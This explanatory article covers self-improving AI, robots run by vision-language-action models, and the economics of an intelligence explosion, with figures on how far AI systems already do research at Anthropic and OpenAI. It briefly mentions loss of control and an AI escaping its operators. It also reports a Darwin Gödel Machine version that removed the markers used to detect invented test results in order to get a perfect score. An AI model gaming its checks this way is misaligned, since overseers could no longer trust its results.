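# Self-improving AI with control over the physical world: catastrophic and economic risks, and how they compare with present harms

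## What does it mean for an AI model to improve itself and act in the physical world?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or machine movements after training on many examples. The best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these models now use them for part of the research on the next generation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside those companies. Engineers have also begun to connect generative models to robots, laboratory instruments and other machinery, so a model's output can make a machine move.

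Some researchers think that AI that can both improve itself and act in the physical world could transform economies, give enormous power to a few people or governments, or cause a catastrophe. Others expect slow and limited change, or think that present harms, those that AI systems already in use cause or contribute to, deserve attention first. The dispute is hard to follow without some vocabulary, partly because people use "self-improvement" to mean quite different things.

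### From predicting text to using tools

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During pretraining, the model reads text from websites, books and code collections and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant, so developers follow pretraining with post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. To turn the model into an agent, engineers connect it to ordinary software, often called a harness, that gives it a goal and a list of tools, such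 as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or somebody stops it. The model itself only produces output, and the tools available to it determine what that output can affect.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

A model can train on its own checked outputs. Suppose it writes fifty solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer. A program discards the solutions that end in the wrong number, training on the rest adjusts the model's weights, and the improved model moves on to harder problems. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision, with each round building on the one before. They allow outside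 help from automatic checkers or other models. Their account also covers models that choose training data. In one case they review, researchers used a language model's ratings to build a filter that kept only educational web pages, and a model trained on those pages scored higher on standard tests than one trained on unfiltered text. This approach needs a quick and reliable check. Mathematics and programming have one, but Chan and colleagues expect that progress in a field like biology may have to wait for slower and noisier feedback from real experiments.

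An agent can also rewrite the software around its model, called the harness, without changing the model's weights. An agent that keeps losing its place in long tasks might edit its harness to save notes to a file, run the new version on a set of test tasks, and keep the edit if it completes more of them. This is quick because it requires no training, but the possible gains are probably smaller because the model stays the same. Yang and colleagues treat such "self-evolving agents", which adapt through tools, memory and feedback, separately from improvement of the model itself.

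Another kind of self-improvement is the automation of AI research, in which AI systems write the code, run the experiments and choose the ideas, as people now do to make new models. One generation of systems helps to build the next rather than editing itself, and the new generation may have a different design and will have different weights. The help can come through better training methods or better chips. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Most of the argument about runaway progress concerns this kind of self-improvement.

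The usual umbrella term is recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that writers use it inconsistently. The loosest definition, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, would cover almost every technology in history, while the strictest requires that people no longer take part in the process at all. Here it means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. A model that gets better at translation has improved, but the improvement is recursive only if it also makes the model more useful for building models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the loop can run through a whole organisation of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers, without any single AI rewriting its own code, and that a growing AI share of the work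 does not by itself prove that a sustained loop exists.

### Good's argument and the step it assumes

The idea of self-improving AI goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. But the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, though Good added the condition that it be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

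Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if the machine can design a better one, the better one may not be able to improve on itself by as large a margin, or as quickly. In *The Singularity*, a later analysis of Good's argument, the philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise a proportionality thesis: gains in intelligence must bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If instead a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine still designs a better successor, as Good said, but the total improvement never gets much past 21%. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point in economic terms. An explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs into a bottleneck, an input or task that limits total output however much the other inputs grow.

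None of this refutes Good, but it shows that his conclusion is not certain and depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next and how long each round takes.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" can also mislead, because some economists use it for a mathematical case in which AI capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells a simple example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, since some physical limit would interrupt the process first.

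Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case. Here the term has Chan and colleagues' looser meaning, an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of people, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. In some models, such as the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), acceleration and infinite progress occur under the same conditions. Ord shows that if each cycle of self-improvement takes some minimum time, progress can keep accelerating without ever heading for infinity. An objection to literal infinity therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion in the looser, more worrying sense.

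### Four routes into the physical world

A model's output is information, which can change the physical world only through a person or an actuator (any device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a robot arm, a valve or a drone's motor).

Directing people requires less equipment than any other way for an AI agent to act in the physical world. With an email account and a budget, an agent can order parts, book a courier, hire a contractor or give a technician step-by-step instructions. Because people do the physical work, the agent can accomplish nearly any task that people can, but only at human speed, and someone may ask what the job is for and refuse to do it.

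Computers control connected pumps, locks, heating systems, electrical switches, and production lines. An agent with the right permissions or a stolen password can send the same commands that an operator would. Each machine does only what its builders designed it to do, which limits what the agent can do. But the machines are already installed, and some control things people depend on.

In an automated laboratory, a model proposes an experiment, robotic equipment mixes the samples, instruments take measurements, and the results go back to the model, which proposes the next experiment. This is directly relevant to self-improvement because it gives the model checked results from the physical world, like those it can easily get in mathematics. Getting them is much slower than in mathematics, though, because physical steps such as growing a cell culture take time however good the software is.

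Most people picture AI that acts in the physical world as a robot or vehicle. The usual term is embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the world through a machine. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe it as combining the body of a classical factory robot, which has little autonomy or reasoning, with the planning ability of a chatbot agent, which has no body. They concede that the name is partly a marketing device to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. Still, the combination changes the risk, because a misunderstanding that would make a chatbot write a wrong sentence can make a robot collide with something.

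### How a vision-language-action model works

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a photograph, so the system can already recognize things like cups and sinks. They then train it further on recordings that pair camera images with the robot's movements. People made many of these recordings by steering the robot by remote control. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) recounts how the first model of this kind, RT-2, coded movements as text tokens, so that the network produced a motion in the same way as a sentence. Many newer designs add a separate component that starts from random noise and refines it into a smooth movement in a few steps.

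Suppose someone tells a robot to put the cup in the sink. The model receives that instruction and the latest camera images, and produces a short run of movements, typically 10 to 50 according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026). The robot carries them out in order, and the model then produces the next run from new images and the same instruction. Computing movements in batches lets a model that runs only a few times a second control a robot that needs new commands tens of times a second.

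Most of these models use only current observations, so a robot running one could not tell whether it had already salted the soup. Kadam and Parsa describe some that keep a memory of earlier images. Training data is a more basic difficulty, because the internet is full of text but has almost no records of the forces and joint angles involved in wiping a table. Developers trained one well-known model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, a little over a year of continuous movement. Developers now also use video of people doing chores, data from simulated robots, and records of the robots' own attempts, including failures.

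Kadam and Parsa report a test on π0.5, the successor to π0, which suggests that general knowledge from the web gives limited help with physical skill. The model's developers left out one part of the training data at a time and measured the effect. Data from other robots and other environments mattered for performance in homes that the robot had never seen. Web data helped mainly with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was too small to tell from chance. The test covered only one model, and a stronger base model might get more out of the same data, but the result is a reason not to assume that better language models automatically make better robots.

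### The argument as five claims

The case for expecting something drastic from self-improving AI with physical reach runs through five claims:

1. AI systems can automate AI research.
2. Automating it speeds up AI progress.
3. The gains carry over to physical work.
4. Physical capacity then grows fast.
5. Society cannot adapt in time, or cannot keep control.

Each of them can fail separately. AI systems might write nearly all the code at an AI company and still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running, so people would still determine how fast the research moves. Companies have started to publish figures on how much of the research AI systems do now.

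Even fully automating AI research might not speed up progress for long. That depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is above 1, fully automated research accelerates, because each round of improvement adds enough digital researchers to more than offset the growing difficulty of the problems. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. Chan and colleagues also list other frictions, including training runs that can last three months or more and shortages of computing power for experiments.

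Progress could also be fast but narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help optimise AI systems from the broader abilities that matter in the rest of the economy, and the first could improve quickly with little effect on the second. Chan and colleagues accept that a system might be superhuman in some scientific fields and still clumsy at handling objects.

Even if AI became good at physical work, the machines to do that work would still have to be built. In a scenario called an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, and production accelerates. Its speed depends on the doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as the number of robots takes to double. Mines, power stations and building permits all affect the doubling time, and better software affects some of them much more than others.

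The claim about society differs in that it compares how fast threats develop with how fast people can respond. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could accelerate the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time. The worst outcomes here include loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. AI might also speed up safety research and the work of governments, which would help society respond.

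Later developments on the list could be dangerous even if earlier ones never happen. Ordinary engineering could allow robots to multiply without an intelligence explosion, and gradual disempowerment does not require sudden acceleration. Some dangerous paths do not require robots either. An AI system that escaped its operators' control could do considerable damage through computer networks and through people it persuaded or paid.

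## How much of AI research can AI systems do now?

Most of the evidence on how much AI research AI systems can do comes from the companies that build them. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing tests are not good enough to measure or forecast this kind of automation, and that outsiders depend on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The most important of the few independent checks came out in November 2026, after the company under study had removed much of the evidence.

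### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into the shared codebase its products run on, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The share is measured in lines of code and is probably a little low, because the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated. Most companies seem to be well behind. In a January comparison by Fortune (2026), Anthropic put its own share at 70% to 90%, while Microsoft and Salesforce had given figures of about 30%, Microsoft's from the previous April.

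In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which comes closer to showing who decides what code should do than a record of who typed each line. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. As Raj describes it in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from level 0, where AI takes no part, to level 5, where it works with no person involved. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and it worked at level 3 or above on more than 90%. Anthropic found no area of the work at level 5.

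The company built the index from internal records such as workplace messages on Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. This is a weakness, because they were grading the company's own models. The index could also show a large jump after only a modest improvement in Claude, if many tasks were just short of the "leads" level in February and all reached it within a few months. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

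OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI's own measurements, as reported by Help Net Security, show that even among successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, people had to step in on more than half. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

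### Task horizons, and why they stopped being readable

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known outside measure. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time how long skilled people take to do each one. They run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Timing people gives METR a common scale for tests of very different difficulty. The original set ran from single steps that take a few seconds to research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

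Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two years later. In METR's older trend, the horizon doubled every seven months. Anthropic now estimates a doubling time of roughly four months, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later METR update, gives about three and a half months.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says the longest task takes a person about 30 hours and guesses from other test scores that Mythos Preview's true horizon was around 40 hours. When a model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of very long ones, and one more success or failure can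 move it by hours. Fixing this means writing longer tasks and paying skilled people to spend days on each.

A horizon of 16 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on self-contained tasks of that length which METR can score. It doesn't mean that the model can do two days of a researcher's job unattended. At 80% reliability, horizons are much shorter, and Todd expected Mythos Preview's to be about six hours.

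### Working examples of AI improving AI

AI systems have already improved AI in small ways. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. Google used it to speed up a routine used in training Gemini by 23% on average. This cut total training time by about 1%, because the routine accounts for only a small part of it. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found also recovered about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. These savings are large at Google's size, but a 1% cut in training time does not noticeably speed up the next improvement.

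The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues also published in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while the language model inside it stays fixed. It saved every version that still worked in an archive, and later rounds could start from these saved versions. After 80 rounds, its success rate on a sample of SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, had risen from 20% to 50%. But when the researchers asked the system to stop inventing the results of tests it had not run, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect invented results.

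By January 2026, Claude Code, the tool programmers use to work with Claude, was writing about 90% of its own code, according to Fortune, though engineers decided what to build. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a gain in real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Comparing models on the same code is more informative, and it shows a very large improvement in under a year.

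Using a model to filter training data also saves computing power. In one project that Yang and colleagues review, it let a fairly small language model reach a given test score with 40% less computing power than the previous best method.

Automating an entire research project is harder. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu et al., *Nature*, March 2026) describes a system that generates ideas, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts the paper. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and only one passed peer review. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts it as the first fully AI-generated paper accepted by a peer-reviewed workshop. The models behind this result were much weaker than today's, but the workshop also had a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference.

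A stronger result followed in April 2026. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized production models.

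### Research without a score to aim at

AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Anthropic's agents all worked to improve an automatically computed score, and much of AI research can be scored this way. But somebody has to decide which score is worth improving and whether a higher score reflects real progress.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, which is the part of research that benchmarks usually measure, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors might be hard on an approach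 that differs from their own. Still, this is a better test of research ability than a benchmark, because the agents had no published answer to copy and the people judging them knew the problem better than anybody else.

A similar gap exists in ordinary programming. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), Whitfill and colleagues at METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. A fix can pass every test and still break something the tests don't cover, or leave code that the next programmer can't follow. However, the agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human programmer would. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.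 They are judging their own company's model, but the maintainers' verdict on older models doesn't contradict their view.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. It favoured Claude Opus 4.5 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. The test included only moments when the researcher had made a mistake, so these figures don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers. On 127 other moments where the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at noticing that a line of work has gone wrong, which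 is useful, but their suggestions are still usually worse than those of a good researcher who is working well.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

METR (2026) estimated how much more a researcher would get done overall if code output rose by a factor *M* and coding had taken up a share β of the researcher's time. Under Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic formula, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of *M*^β. If code output rises eightfold and coding had taken up half the researcher's time, that factor is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. METR's estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. These figures could be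 too low because they assume AI helps only with code, or too high because AI-written code can be wordier, so that eight times the lines do less than eight times the work.

A stricter limit applies if the rest of the work can't change at all. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Cobb-Douglas figure is higher because, in that model, quickly written code can replace some of the other work. A researcher might build four versions of an idea and compare them instead of thinking hard about which one to build. But then somebody has to read the results, and each version needs computing power to run. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

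When AI makes code easier to produce, people also write things they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they shouldn't be counted as four years of saved research. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, made this point in 2025, when it guessed that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive.

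A gain in researchers' output need not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because progress also depends on computing power and on training runs that take months. How much it does speed up progress is disputed. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether staff were really four times as productive, but estimates that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough to double the pace, while Anthropic's reasoning implies roughly fortyfold.

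### Is the research itself moving faster?

Code counts and staff surveys are indirect evidence. The argument depends on whether models are improving faster than they used to, and whether AI is the reason.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the company again found no sustained doubling due to AI, though it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

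METR published that review on 5 November alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Most of that help came from people using models as research assistants. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI "can't yet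 make the most important contributions to model training on its own". He agreed that AI was speeding up the research and said it was hard to tell by how much.

This conflicts with Anthropic's September finding less than it seems. The interval runs from a 1.5-fold speed-up to nearly a threefold one, and if AI caused most but not all of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone had not quite doubled the pace. Anthropic's policy sets a looser test. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the policy as requiring progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and a plausible case that automation is the cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the company has already met it.

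The 1.9 figure is tentative because it comes from test scores, and models can gain on tests without gaining as much in useful work. It also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably describe a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. McCandlish says the details would help other developers go faster, which is plausible but also convenient for Anthropic. However, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not looking to confirm its own forecast.

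The study also provides evidence in the dispute over how much researchers' output speeds up progress. Staff with access to the most capable internal model now said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were exaggerating, as people in such surveys tend to, the true gain was smaller, yet the overall pace had nearly doubled. If METR is right about the cause, this suggests that a fortyfold gain isn't needed and that Redwood Research's estimate was closer.

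AI systems now do most of the coding and much of the experimental work at Anthropic, though people still choose the problems, and the company's models seem to be improving faster as a result. METR has published no comparable study of OpenAI or Google. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the pace at Anthropic from rising further, but Anthropic redacted parts of the study, including the analysis behind that statement. A faster pace this year also does not by itself mean that the self-improvement loop can sustain itself.

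## Could self-improvement speed up on its own?

METR's November study found that AI progress at Anthropic was almost twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. It left open whether progress would keep accelerating if the company stopped adding staff and chips. Better AI speeds up research, but the easier problems get solved first, so each new discovery takes more work. Most recent work on self-improving AI starts with economists' standard equation for weighing these two effects.

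### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when a system can do the same work with half the computing power. Let *R* stand for research effort, for now simply the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, the equation is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *R*^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ covers what happens when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and below 1 they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast the remaining problems get harder. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, the percentage by which software improves in, say, a month:

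growth rate = *R*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. Chan and colleagues cite evidence of this from computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where steady progress has taken more and more researchers.

If AI does all the research, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so it rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β. This means the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, must be above 1.

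With λ = 1, each doubling of *A* multiplies the pace by 2^(1−1/*r*), which is about 0.84 at *r* = 0.8, 1.12 at *r* = 1.2 and 1.39 at *r* = 1.9. After ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the pace would be less than a fifth of its starting value at *r* = 0.8, about three times that value at *r* = 1.2, and about 27 times at *r* = 1.9.

The weakest step is linking *R* to *A*. It is easy to defend when better software makes AI cheaper to run, because the money saved can pay for more copies. When better software makes AI more intelligent, someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers one more intelligent researcher is worth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also makes research labour proportional to the level of software, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable" for gains in capability. The assumption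 might be too cautious, since many mediocre researchers may never replace one genius. Ord points out that an equation about efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI system could also put effort into becoming more intelligent.

### Estimating the returns to research

When software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is efficiency's growth rate divided by research effort's growth rate. If efficiency doubles every eight months and research effort doubles every year, *r* is 1.5.

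Neither growth rate is easy to measure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects studies of how quickly training has become more efficient, measured by the computing needed to bring a system to a fixed standard. Efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every four to six months in translation, and every 25 days in the video game Dota. For language models, the central estimate was eight months, with a 95% confidence interval from five to 14. After adding evidence on the falling cost of running models, Forethought estimated a doubling time of about six months. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put *r* above 1.

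Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

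The estimates measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield. That count misleads if useful ideas came from a neighbouring field that was growing at a different rate. A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from that growth or depended on it, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training and better tools, which could make them too low. The evidence leans towards an *r* above 1, but not strongly enough to rule out a lower value.

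Chan and colleagues calculate what would follow if the central estimates were right. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by about 1.31 and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start from an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If *r* stays constant and no other bottleneck appears, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. What takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

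A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, while the standard model assumes that λ is at most 1. But the result doesn't depend heavily on it. With λ = 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold pace arrives after about two years, and at *r* = 1.2 it takes about three. The calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump that full automation would probably bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing capacity could run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as current ones.

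### How strong is the loop today?

All of this assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, a 10% gain in software efficiency raises research effort by less than 10%. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by multiplying the returns to research, *r*, by the share of each efficiency gain that comes back as extra research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Under full automation the share is 100%, so the condition is again that *r* is above 1.

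They estimate the share with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They set the returns to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. At that value, the next doubling will arrive as quickly as the last only if the 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

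The actual gain in productivity per point seems to be about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI tools. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, which an average since early 2025 would not show.

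The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. It drops from 15% to about 13% per point if the returns to research are 1.2 instead of 1, and to about 8%, below the current figure, if they are 1.9. It would be higher than 15% if research inputs are now growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. That is quite possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

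In the November study, Anthropic staff claimed a twelvefold gain. An increase from fourfold to twelvefold would mean more than 15% per point if the newer model were less than about seven points better. But self-reports are weak evidence, and research effort includes computing power as well as researchers' productivity. About the most anyone can conclude from these numbers is that self-improvement is not yet speeding up on its own but is getting closer to doing so.

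### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If millions of AI systems doing research had to share the same chips, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

How much a compute bottleneck matters depends on how far careful thinking can replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula from economics in which a number, ρ, represents how easily one input can replace another. When ρ is below zero, the scarcer input eventually limits output. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. At ρ = −1, with equal weight on thinking and computing, they could at most double its speed. Even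 the thirtyfold limit would allow 30 years of software progress in one year, so a compute bottleneck would not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion.

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from how AI companies had responded to changes in the relative price of staff and computing, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unknown whether they do. More efficient software doesn't settle the question, because it reduces the computing each experiment needs but also makes frontier models larger in effect, and the experiments may have to grow with them.

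The usual proposal for getting around the problem is to learn more from small experiments. Researchers already use small training runs to predict the performance of much larger ones, and AI might get better at this. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scales and only 1.5 a year at small ones. Some of the best ideas, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), help much more in large models. If that is true of most good ideas, small experiments will miss them, and progress with a fixed stock of chips will be disappointing. But researchers may have found ideas suited to large computers because they expected to have them. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different ideas.

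### Data and tasks that resist automation

Language models got most of their knowledge from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the internet isn't growing fast enough to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also find it hard to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Systems can get around these limits by practising on problems with checkable answers, a method that suits much of AI research as well as mathematics and programming.

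Researchers disagree about how much of past progress came from better data. On one view, better data explains most of the apparent improvement in algorithms. Some improvements in data, such as filtering out bad web pages, can happen only once. It is easier to expand the supply of practice problems, which AI systems may be able to write themselves.

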